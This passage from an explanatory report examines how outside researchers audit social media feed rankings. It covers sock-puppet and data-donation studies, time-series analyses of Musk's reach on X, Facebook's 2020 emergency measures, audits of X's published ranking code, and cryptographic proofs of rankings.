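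Without that comparison, a feed's own figures can mislead. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used records from a Chinese short-video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked at random. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched an average of 34 percent of a video when the ordinary ranking selected it and 13 percent when it was picked at random. Much of a video's apparent appeal depends on whom the app shows it to. If viewing of comedy clips rises, an outsider can't tell whether the clips got better or the app started showing them to keener viewers. A company can find out by inserting random videos. Outsiders need a substitute for the missing feed, and their methods differ mainly in which one they use.

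### Sock-puppet accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system shows them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each account first watched 25 videos on a chosen topic, then waited a day while TikTok registered the interest. For the next 15 days, it scrolled through the For You feed for about an hour a day and skipped videos outside its interest after a second or two.

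Outside researchers cannot see the feed an account would have received under different conditions, so they usually compare its feed with that of a second account that differs in one respect. The main difficulty is giving both accounts the same history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) did this by cloning TikTok accounts after a shared initial run, then trying different feed controls on the copies.

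Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US election. A language model controlled each account. It followed one of 14 personas based on census and polling data and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts. X's ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than its time-ordered feed did.

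The researchers also changed the age, gender or location on some profiles while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. On average, this made almost no difference. Within single personas, it made a statistically significant difference about twice as often as chance would predict. Roughly half of those differences are therefore probably due to chance, and the audit can't distinguish them from real effects.

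An earlier audit came closer to finding an undisclosed penalty. In *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) used controlled accounts to like, follow and search on YouTube, Reddit and X. On X, interactions with political posts or their creators affected the feed quite differently from other interactions, which the researchers call strong evidence that X ranked politics down. Morosini and colleagues later found more political posts in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. X may have changed its ranking between the two studies, or both findings may be true, since a feed can contain many political posts but respond weakly when a user seeks out more.

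Sock-puppet accounts, which are bots set up to act like users, imitate people poorly. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal programmed a TikTok bot to linger on sad videos, and within half an hour the app was showing it a stream of depressing ones. According to AlgorithmWatch, Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such effect. TikTok could have changed its system, or the bots could have behaved differently. Most bots also run in a desktop browser, while most people use the phone app.

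Scheduled accounts can miss ranking changes meant to retain users. A puppet account that logs in every day would never trigger an override for people who seem about to quit, like the one in the invented case of Dana's photo app.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose researchers suspect that an app has raised the share of one kind of content from 10 to 12 percent of slots, where a slot is one position in a feed. They want a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and that detects a real rise of this size 80 percent of the time. The number of independent slots they need in each group is:

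n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, 0.10 and 0.12, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5 and 80 percent targets. The answer is about 3,840 slots per group, which 39 accounts could view in an afternoon at 100 slots each.

But slots in the same account are correlated. An account classed as a football fan, for example, gets football throughout its feed. If m is the number of slots per account and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number of slots grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 slots per account and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 5.95, so the researchers need about 22,850 slots, or 229 accounts, per group.

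Scrolling further barely reduces the number of accounts auditors need. At 1,000 slots per account, they would still need 196 accounts per group, and no amount of scrolling would bring that number below 192.

By this standard, an audit with 1,120 accounts in four conditions is large enough to detect a two-point change when all its personas are pooled. Each persona has about 20 accounts per condition. With 100 slots per account and the same correlation, the smallest rise the audit could reliably detect within one persona is from 10 to about 17 percent.

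Targeted adjustments are far harder to detect. If the app raised the share from 10 to 12 percent for only one user in ten, the average would rise to just 10.2 percent. The researchers would then need about 21,200 accounts per group to detect the change, unless they could guess which users were affected.

### Data donation and browser extensions

Researchers can ask real users for their records instead of imitating users. In the European Union, people can download their data from most online services and pass it on. Volunteers can also install a browser extension that records the feed as they read it. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used an extension called Horus, which logged the tweets on a volunteer's screen and whether the volunteer liked or retweeted them. In the 15 months to January 2024, Horus had 2,258 installations, 739 of them by people active on Twitter, and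 recorded 16.7 million tweet views.

Volunteers are rarely typical users. Clément Henin, a researcher AlgorithmWatch interviewed, prefers downloaded records because only people keen on auditing will install a plug-in. Both downloaded and plug-in records also cover only what the user saw, so they omit any post that the ranking pushed out of sight.

An extension can partly fill that gap by collecting a ranked feed and a time-ordered feed for the same person at the same moment, as Milli and colleagues did in February 2023. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to see which accounts gained from the ranking. In a politically balanced group of 376 people, Elon Musk appeared in the time-ordered feeds of 25 percent and in the ranked feeds of 48 percent. The collection ran from 11 to 27 February, including the days when, according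 to Platformer, engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000.

Comparing paired feeds is about as close as outsiders can get to seeing the feed users would have had without a ranking change. However, some of Musk's gain in visibility could have come from the ordinary ranking formula, which weights replies heavily, rather than from a hidden change.

Extensions can also re-rank feeds, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an extension intercepted posts from Facebook, X or Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order. The control group's feeds passed through the same server unaltered, so any delay affected both groups. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30 percent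 of their social media use on a desktop computer, which excluded people who used social media almost entirely on a phone. Such an experiment measures the effect of the researchers' ranking, but can't show how the company produced its own.

### How an audit's design can change its result

Nobody can check an audit of a real platform against the truth, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a platform where they knew it. They trained a model on the Horus records to predict likes and retweets, then generated feeds for 6,363 real French Twitter accounts over 15 days in March 2023. Each account got one feed ranked by predicted engagement and one in time order. The researchers then audited these feeds in several ways. The platform stayed the same throughout, yet the results differed a good deal:

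| Choice in the audit | Result with one design | Result with another |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts followed | 10 to 100: ranked tweets are 1.7 times as old as time-ordered ones | Realistic numbers: 5.8 times as old |
| Tweets read per session | First 10: ranking cuts the variety of authors by 40 percent | Realistic lengths: by 30 percent |
| Measure of exposure, for a far-left party among far-left users | People reached: 10 percent fewer | Tweets shown: 34 percent more |

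The findings in the last row can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Suppose a time-ordered feed shows one of the party's tweets to each of ten people, and the ranked feed shows two to each of nine. The ranked feed reaches one fewer person but raises the party's views from ten to 18, so an auditor could truthfully report either that the ranking suppresses the party or that it promotes it.

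The results also depended on which users the researchers studied. Across all users, the ranking showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 70 percent more often than chronological order did. When the researchers divided users by politics, they found that most of this apparent bias to the right came from the ranking showing people more tweets from their own side. Far-left users saw 42 percent more tweets from communist members and 31 percent fewer from the centrist governing party. They also saw more from some far-right members, apparently because both groups are hostile to elites.

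The simulation's figures are a poor guide to how Twitter treated politicians, because one day's clicks don't affect the next day's feed and the figures differ from those in Twitter's own published audit. They are better evidence about audits, and a strong reason to check, before trusting a sock puppet's results, how many accounts it followed and how far it scrolled.

### Repeated snapshots of a public feed

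Some feeds are the same for everyone, such as Reddit's r/popular, which lists the site's busiest current posts. Researchers can record these feeds without puppet accounts or volunteers. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, saved the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They collected 224,121 snapshots containing 134,661 different posts, and studied 10,000 of them in detail.

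Frequent snapshots show what happened to a post just before and after it moved. To estimate the effect of comments, the researchers matched posts that were similar in age and other respects but had received different numbers of comments in the previous ten minutes. Posts with more recent comments climbed the feed and stayed on it longer. Climbing then brought them more comments, so the ranking partly creates the popularity it is based on.

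The team also tested the common suspicion that platforms promote hostility because it keeps people active. Among posts with equally busy threads, those with a higher share of toxic or moderator-removed comments did not stay on r/popular significantly longer. Posts in higher positions drew more of these comments, but only because they drew more comments overall. This is fairly good evidence against a hidden bonus for hostility on r/popular, but it offers little evidence about personalised feeds, where such a bonus would do more to hold each user's attention.

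Snapshots don't capture posts that never reach the visible list. If Reddit had kept a subject out of the top 100 for the whole 11 months, the data would contain no posts about it, and so no point at which they disappeared.

*Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) studies Bluesky, a social network where independent operators run thousands of feeds. It compares posts with identical text that were available to the same feed at the same time. In 33 percent of 64,853 sets of such posts across 250 feeds, one copy appeared while another was missing. Posts by authors whom a feed had never shown before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where a post scores 1 divided by its position, roughly the drop from fifth place to seventh. The wording can't explain this gap because it is identical, but a rule against newcomers could, as could a formula that relies on an author's past popularity.

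### Sudden breaks in a time series

When a company changes its ranking for everyone on one day, researchers can use the day before as a substitute for the feed people would have seen without the change. One way to find the date is to keep a running total of how far each day's figure is above or below the overall average, and look for the point where the total changes direction. If an account gets 100 views a day for ten days and 130 a day for the next ten, the average is 115. The total falls by 15 a day to −150 on day ten, the last day before the increase, and then climbs back to zero.

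News, holidays and elections also cause breaks in the data, so researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which adds a comparison series that the suspected change should not have affected. If the account being studied gains 30 views a day and similar accounts gain 10 over the same period, the estimated effect is 20 views a day.

The 2023 boost for Musk's posts is a useful test of outside detection because so much is known about it from inside the company. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) compares views of Musk's tweets with their level in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February the running average rose to four standard deviations above that level, while President Biden's tweets showed no such rise. Musk's tweets got more likes and replies in total but no more per view, so there was no sign that they had become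 more appealing. The method detected a boost by a factor of 1,000, but it might well miss a factor of 1.2.

Detecting slower changes requires longer records. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), Talaga, Wertz and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts that 40 American news organisations published from 2016 to early 2025. Using software, they found 11 breaks in the number of reactions to these posts. Between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook's owner Meta was reducing news and political content, reactions to news fell by 78 percent on average, although the organisations posted more. Reactions to 21 other pages, including Walmart's and the National Football League's, rose by 78 percent.

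The researchers also checked whether Facebook had lost users or the public had lost interest in news, and found neither. They counted reactions because outsiders can't see most view counts, so part of the fall might come from readers who still saw the news but stopped responding. The dates of the breaks are weaker evidence than the comparison with other pages. The paper lists 399 Facebook policy announcements over those nine years, about one every eight days, so almost any break will fall close to one.

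### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

The best-documented ranking change found by outsiders affected an experiment in which Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a time-ordered feed during the 2020 election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ordinary feed, which served as the experiment's baseline, changed partway through. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. The measures were already public in outline, but Bagchi and colleagues found their probable effect in a dataset of link views that Meta had released to researchers. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than in the surrounding months.

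Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content rose 70 percent under time order, which means that the ranked feed contained about 41 percent less of it than the time-ordered feed. If the emergency measures account for a 24 percent cut, the ranked feed would normally have contained only about 22 percent less. This correction is rough because the measures began some 40 days into a 90-day experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A wave of false claims after the election may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

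Details of only 12 of the 63 measures are public. They come from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write (*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, 2024). One measure reduced a post's distribution in proportion to how likely the software rated it to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60 percent likely to break the rules lost 60 percent of its reach. Facebook withdrew that measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. It dropped another, aimed at posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. The "ordinary" feed in the experiment therefore ranked posts in at least three different ways over the course of the study.

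The original authors replied that their results had always been a comparison with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that their conclusions stand. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they also pointed to a passage in their paper acknowledging that changes to the algorithm could affect how readers interpret it. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Both statements can be true, because a paper can include a general caution about algorithm changes without naming the 63 changes.

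Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science* printed an editorial alongside the criticism that the measures may have affected the paper's conclusions. The dispute still matters because the collaboration is still publishing. In July 2026, it reported that few users saw much untrustworthy content during the election and that removing it did not measurably change beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

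The measures made Facebook's feed more reliable, so they do not suggest that the company was secretly trying to keep people online for longer. Their withdrawal is more open to suspicion, since Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said the company ended them for the sake of growth. The team could study this only because Meta had released the data, and Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022.

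### The jump in Musk's reach in July 2024

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump on X shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped around then and stayed higher on average through late October. They located the break with a running total like the one described above, then compared Musk with other prominent political accounts. The last column of the table shows how much more Musk's figures grew than the others'.

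| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

The researchers suggest that X may have adjusted its algorithm in its owner's favour. X did not answer a request for comment. The suspicion is reasonable given what Platformer reported about 2023. Musk's extra growth was also largest in views, which is the pattern a ranking boost would tend to produce.

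The size of the effect is less certain than it looks. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports an estimated boost of 6.4 million views per post beyond the rise in other accounts. But Musk's account started far ahead, averaging nearly 5 million views according to the published figures. If every account had grown by the same 57 percent, Musk's would still have gained about 2.5 million more views than the others without any special treatment.

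The assassination attempt is an obvious alternative explanation for the timing, and Pixel Envy's blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* notes that the paper never mentions it. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025) documents a surge in social media posts about the shooting, which quickly became the dominant topic. Musk had just taken a side in the biggest story in the country, and many people would have looked for his posts about it. Likes per view also rose, by about 46 percent for the other accounts and 20 percent for Musk. When engineers boosted Musk's posts in February 2023, responses per view did not rise. An excited audience therefore explains the 2024 rise more easily than a boost does.

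A second part of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic ones, using 56,184 posts. It found a break in engagement on 14 July across both groups. Republican accounts gained about 950,000 more views per post, but retweets did not differ significantly by party. The groups were poorly matched because the Democrats were all politicians, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

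Comparing people's ranked and time-ordered feeds from the weeks around 13 July would separate the explanations better. If X had boosted Musk, his posts would have taken up a larger share of the ranked feeds and about the same share of the time-ordered ones. If Musk had simply posted more, both shares would have risen. Greater public interest is harder to rule out, because a ranking that predicts engagement would promote a suddenly popular account even if nobody had changed the code.

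### Intent and cause

Even a well-measured pattern usually has several possible causes. Efstratiou and colleagues confirmed that right-leaning accounts gained more than others from Twitter's ranking in early 2023, but the advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. The gap can therefore be explained without a rule favouring conservatives. Engagement weights that reward anger would produce it, and so would a boost to Musk that spilled over to the accounts he promoted. These explanations look alike in people's feeds, although choosing the weights would be a decision about the ranking formula and the boost would override it.

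Intent is even harder to establish from outside the platform. In 2021 Der Spiegel described internal TikTok documents saying that the For You feed held back some videos that users would find interesting, because the frustration made the app more addictive. An auditor who noticed those videos missing could have explained it innocently, by a rule for variety or a model that predicted badly, and would have needed the documents to learn the reason.

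## Inspecting the code and the platform's own records

The company's code and records can show why a post appeared where it did in a feed. Suppose a user sees post B above post A. The logs might record that the model scored A at 0.40 and B at 0.32, and that the system then multiplied A's score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow its author. That leaves A at 0.30, just below B. An engineer can rerun the ranking without the multiplier and see A move above B, while outside auditors can only approximate this comparison.

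To explain even this one placement, the engineer needs the code, the settings in force at that moment, the trained model and the data the system held about that user. X has published much of its code and some of its settings, but not its live ranking model or the data for any particular feed.

### X's code releases

X first published ranking code on 31 March 2023, when Elon Musk said the code would let anyone determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the site would probably show people. The table lists the main releases since then.

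| Release | What X added | What X left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code, with a separate document listing engagement weights | Trained models, data and much of the code for detecting abuse |
| July 2023 | An update that included boosts for creators | Trained models and data |
| September 2025 | A rebuilt feed that can use labels from Grok, X's language model | Ranking models, Grok's prompts and the live settings |
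| January 2026 | A rewritten system in a new repository, built around a ranking model called Phoenix | Engagement weights, the trained model and its training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained version of Phoenix, tools for classifying posts, and code for placing advertisements | Engagement weights, the full model and parts needed to build the program |
| August 2026 | Working weights, visibility filters, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix | The live trained model, prompts, the advertising auction and some cut-offs |

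Messing saw nothing to suggest that the parts of Twitter's code published in March 2023 were fake, but called the release highly redacted. Twitter had just raised the price of its data to about $500,000 a year, so few researchers could afford to compare the code with what the site did. Some early readers wrongly reported that the code demoted tweets about Ukraine, when the passage belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product.

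Musk promised regular updates to the 2023 code and mostly failed to deliver them. The repository received substantive updates in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today overstates the failure in writing that X never updated the code. Still, two updates in two and a half years could hardly keep pace with the live algorithm, which Musk said in March 2023 would change every 24 to 48 hours.

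On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish a new algorithm within seven days and to follow it with monthly releases and notes explaining each change, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January. The next update that X describes in its notes is dated 15 May.

The January release explained the overall design but gave researchers little to test. X said it had withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told the site that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* similarly points out that the design alone can't show whether X systematically favours some political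 content.

In May X supplied a much reduced model in a download of about three gigabytes. Its notes describe a single program that finds and ranks posts from start to finish. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, reports that the code as a whole can't be built, because it refers to more than sixty settings in a module that X left out. Both descriptions can be correct, because the demonstration is a separate Python program, while the missing module belongs to the Rust service that assembles the feed.

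The August release included much more. Antipov reports that it contains the code X uses to train and serve Phoenix, along with artificial data so that outsiders can try it on a small scale. It also includes the labels that limit a post's visibility. One label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the main feed. X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts over the past month.

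### An audit of the 2025 code

Few researchers have audited source code. According to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that involved reading code directly, a study of 59 mobile news apps. The two researchers, at the University of St. Gallen, published their own audit of X's September 2025 code release in November 2026. They chose that release because X's help pages still referred to its repository and because they had started work before the newer repository appeared.

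The release has about 615,000 lines of code but omits the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore started from the finished timeline and worked back towards its sources, a method they call a backwards walk. They used X's announcements and help pages to choose features worth checking, such as Grok and paid verification, and followed the connections from the timeline to each one. They then traced every piece of information a feature uses back to its origin or to something X had not released.

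The spam filter, for example, removes posts that Grok has labelled as spam. It reads the label from a stored set of annotations for each post, but the release doesn't include the code that writes those annotations. An auditor can therefore see exactly how the filter uses the label but can't find out what Grok counts as spam.

Before classifying any code, the researchers checked whether the code that serves the feed calls it. X had rebuilt the feed in 2025 but left three older pipelines in place. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release never defines, including 17 engagement weights and the rule that let verified authors' posts reach strangers. All 36 appear, with their default values, in the July 2023 version, so X was not keeping them secret. Without the check, the audit would have reported hidden mechanisms that the feed no longer runs.

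Code that the main feed no longer uses may still run elsewhere. X's released code still includes a 2023 recommendation service that puts posts from paying accounts first by default, and the code for push notifications calls it. X may have removed the boosts for paying accounts from its feed but kept favouring those accounts in notifications, though only the live settings could confirm that.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted what remained into four tiers:

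| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation score |
| II: Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values X runs it with | The multiplier that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: Interface only | The request for a result, but not how another system produces it | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
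| IV: Opaque | Little more than a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

The reputation formula shows how much a fully inspectable rule gives away. It starts from PageRank, a measure of how well connected an account is through its followers, here called P:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(P)

The system rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. An account with a P of 0.00001 gets 70, and one with a P ten times as high gets 82, before any reduction for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. Anyone can check that calculation, but outsiders can't see how much reputation then affects the ranking, because the 2025 feed uses the score only as an input to a model that X did not release.

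The audit found 13 "dead-ends", places where running code depends on something missing. Four concern how posts are scored: the default ranking model, called Navi; an early version of Phoenix; the service that measures how well a post fits a user's interests; and the data and settings behind the reputation score. Three concern Grok: the prompts and model that produce its labels, the definitions of those labels, and the codes for its topic categories. Another four are the source of the evergreen table, the contents of an index of evergreen videos, the process that assigns some types of verification, and the product that fills the feed's video carousel. The last two are the live values of the 30 ranking weights and the switches that determine which features run.

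Ten of the 13 gaps fall into the two tiers that are hardest to inspect, so publishing a list of settings would do little to close them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrets and security can justify some omissions, since spammers could use a full description of the spam rules to evade them. Outsiders cannot tell which omissions are justified on those grounds.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references through the files and checked each claim about the code themselves. Their findings apply only to the published version. The researchers can't tell how often any rule takes effect or whether X has switched it on.

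### What the 2026 releases fill in

X rewrote the system in January 2026, so its later releases don't correspond exactly to the 13 gaps. The clearest improvement is in the settings. The 2025 code gave the 0.75 multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow only as a default, but the configuration published in August 2026 gives it as a working value.

The August settings also supply the missing values for the rule that limits repeated posts by one author, so readers can now calculate an effect they could previously describe only in general terms. With a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, the author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third keeps about 44 percent.

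X also disclosed more about its ranking model by publishing Phoenix's design and training code, but it has not released the trained weights that determine how the live model behaves. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other omissions, including the prompts used to classify posts, the way X compiles each user's history, and several severity cut-offs that X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. Determining the status of the evergreen lists and resolving the remaining gaps would require a new audit of the rewritten code.

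Settings can also go out of date quickly. In August, the trial that places new posts from small authors around position 16 had a follower limit of 1,000, but Mick read it as 50,000 in December. X may have raised the limit, or the figures may come from different experiment groups, since some settings vary between groups. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that companies match each published version to the one running at the time, so that auditors can date their findings.

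### Language models in the ranking

X uses Grok's technology in two ways, which cause different problems for an auditor. Grok labels posts, for instance as spam or "slop", and other code acts on the labels. Phoenix, the ranking model, is based on Grok's design and predicts users' reactions.

An auditor can look up what triggers an ordinary rule. But the 2025 release does not define Grok's "low quality" label, just as it does not define spam, and a label's name is a poor guide to its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent Muse, where a "safety blocklist" of web addresses included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

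Publishing Grok's prompts would help, but a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. X generates each post's labels once and stores them. An auditor who later runs the same model could get different labels and be unable to tell whether X had interfered or the model's output had varied. Checking a past decision therefore requires the stored labels as well as the prompt and the model.

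One of Grok's 13 annotations classifies a post's politics, with categories that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can log how many posts of each kind it served, under the user's ID. This logging is off by default. Systems that X hasn't published could use those records, and nobody could tell from reading the ranking code.

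Phoenix is also hard to read because it relies on a neural network. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that decisions are moving into neural networks that even a company's own engineers may not understand. The change since 2023 is one of degree. Messing's account shows that the older system's formula already used a neural network's predictions, although Lazzaroni described it as scoring posts by their actual likes and replies. Auditors have mainly lost the list of hundreds of hand-chosen inputs, such as whether a post contained an image, from which they could at least see what the model could take into account.

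An auditor who can't read a model may still be able to test it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts twice, changing only whether the author pays for verification. If a post's score rises from 0.30 to 0.36 when its author is marked as paying, paid status has raised the score by a fifth. Phoenix suits this test because its design stops the posts in a batch from affecting each other's scores, so any difference would have to come from the altered input. The test needs the live model, though, because the small version released in May might have learned to score posts differently.

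### Whether the published code is the code in use

Nobody outside X can confirm that the code it publishes is the code that runs the feed. The company loads many settings only when the system is running and gives different values to different groups of users. The 2025 release contains an option, off by default, that randomly varies the ranking weights for each user every day. X could also add a step after the published ones and leave it out of the repository.

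Outsiders can check some fixed rules against real feeds. The 2025 and August 2026 code both remove posts more than 48 hours old before ranking. If volunteers' extensions recorded many older posts among the ranked ones, the published code would be wrong or incomplete. Finding none would prove much less, since a feed could stay within the age limit and still contain a hidden boost. The check needs care because the 2025 feed's video carousel comes from a product whose code X did not release, and it may follow other rules.

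In July 2026 Musk promised to open-source X's codebase, which would allow a more direct check. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that earlier offers of this kind had fallen short. This time Musk also said that independent reviewers would confirm that the running system matches the public code. On 25 July IT Home reported that X had not named the reviewers or explained how the audit would work.

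Such a review would need access to X's servers as well as its files. The reviewers could build the program from the public code, compare it with the one running, and record which settings it loads. They would also have to repeat the check without warning, because a match on one day is weak evidence of a match on the next. Announcing an audit score in advance is also a problem, because a company can work to raise the score without improving the feed.

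### Cryptographic proofs of a ranking

Cryptography offers a way to check a ranking without trusting the company or seeing its model. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's trained numbers. It can't later swap in another model without the string ceasing to match. For a given feed, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement is that the company knows a w and an r for which both of these hold:

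C = H(w, r) and s = f(w, x)

Here C is the published commitment, H is the function that produces it, w is the model's trained numbers, and r is a random number that stops anyone from guessing w. The function f turns x, the inputs for this user and these posts, into the scores s. If the proof checks out, the committed model produced those scores, and w stays secret.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends this to training with a protocol called ZkAudit. The company also commits to its training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. It can then answer an auditor's question, such as whether the system censors certain items, and attach a proof that it calculated the answer correctly. The data and trained weights remain secret, but the company must reveal the model's design. The researchers demonstrated the method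 on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than the models behind a major feed.

Checking a proof is fast, but producing one typically takes thousands of times as much computing as running the model, or more. X scores about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the feed. If proving each score took ten seconds of computer time, proving all the scores for one feed would take nearly five hours.

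Spot checks would be cheaper. If a company falsifies a share q of its rankings and a checker picks n at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a company falsifies 1 percent of its rankings, a checker has a 95 percent chance of catching it with 300 checks. If it falsifies one in 10,000, the checker needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance. The company would also have to commit to the inputs and scores for every feed before learning which ones the checker had picked. Otherwise it could falsify only the feeds that weren't picked.

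A valid proof covers only the calculation it describes. A proof that covered only the model's scores would not have revealed the 2023 boost that multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, because engineers applied it outside the model. The proof would have to cover the final order of posts, which the user could then compare with the order on their screen.

False inputs are another weakness, because the proof would still be valid if the company gave the committed model a false spam label or left a post out of the candidates. A company can also commit openly to a model that exploits its users, and the proof would show only that the company had used that model.

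### Evidence of why a company changed its ranking

Code can show that an override exists, but it is weak evidence of why someone added it. The bonus for mutual followers in X's August code fits Nikita Bier's explanation, but it fits an attempt to keep people on X longer equally well.

Messing found that the counting code Twitter deleted soon after the 2023 release fed measures of Musk's own account into Duck Duck Goose, a platform for experiments. At least in the past, that platform had helped the company decide which changes to launch, so the code is some evidence of the company's priorities.

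The experiment records could show whether those measures ever decided a launch. They can also show effects that can't be determined from the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that multiplying the scores of paying accounts by two to four could raise their reach by a factor of less than two or more than four, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had tested the boost.

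Suppose two companies each multiply the scores of friends' posts by 1.5. The first company's records show that users had asked for more posts from friends, and that in its test satisfaction rose and time spent didn't change. In the second company's test, time spent rose by 0.4 percent and satisfaction fell by 2 percent, and a manager approved the launch because of the extra time. The code is identical, but the second company knowingly chose longer use over what its users wanted.

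Companies measure time spent in almost every test, so finding it among the results proves little. Records of how a company chose between conflicting aims are better evidence. The 2020 note about Mark Zuckerberg's unwillingness to accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" is useful for this reason, even though it is an employee's account of his position. Rejected experiments are useful for the same reason. If a company often turned down gains in viewing time because users disliked the changes, that would be good evidence against the charge of manipulation.

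Internal documents can mislead when only some of them, or only parts of them, become public. A memo may record one employee's opinion or a plan that the company dropped, and the person who leaks it may leave out less damaging memos. Kentucky's quotation from TikTok's weekly report has a gap, and the missing words could change its meaning. The TikTok document that Der Spiegel described, about holding back videos people would enjoy, is more direct evidence of intent, but confirming that the feed worked that way would still require the code or an experiment record from the same period.

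Whistleblowers can describe decisions that nobody wrote down and explain what the documents meant to the people who used them. Their testimony is stronger when others can check it. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager behind the 2021 leak, brought thousands of pages that journalists could read. Matt Mayberry, who claimed that Instagram withheld likes, worked at another company and offered no records. Platformer's anonymous sources gave the size of Musk's boost and the reason for it, and outside data showed his views jumping at the right time.

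Records are also the best way to establish when a company learned of an effect it hadn't intended, such as the lost sleep in the example of the hypothetical video app. If the company knowingly let the effect continue after that, it was no longer an accident.

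## Hidden control of outcomes in games, and how feeds differ

Game companies have the same commercial reasons as social media companies to keep people active, and they can also make changes users don't see. Hidden control in a game usually changes the player's chance of winning, while a feed's ranking determines which posts reach a person. Because players can count their wins and losses, some of these practices are easier to test than a change to a feed.

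### Displayed odds and near misses

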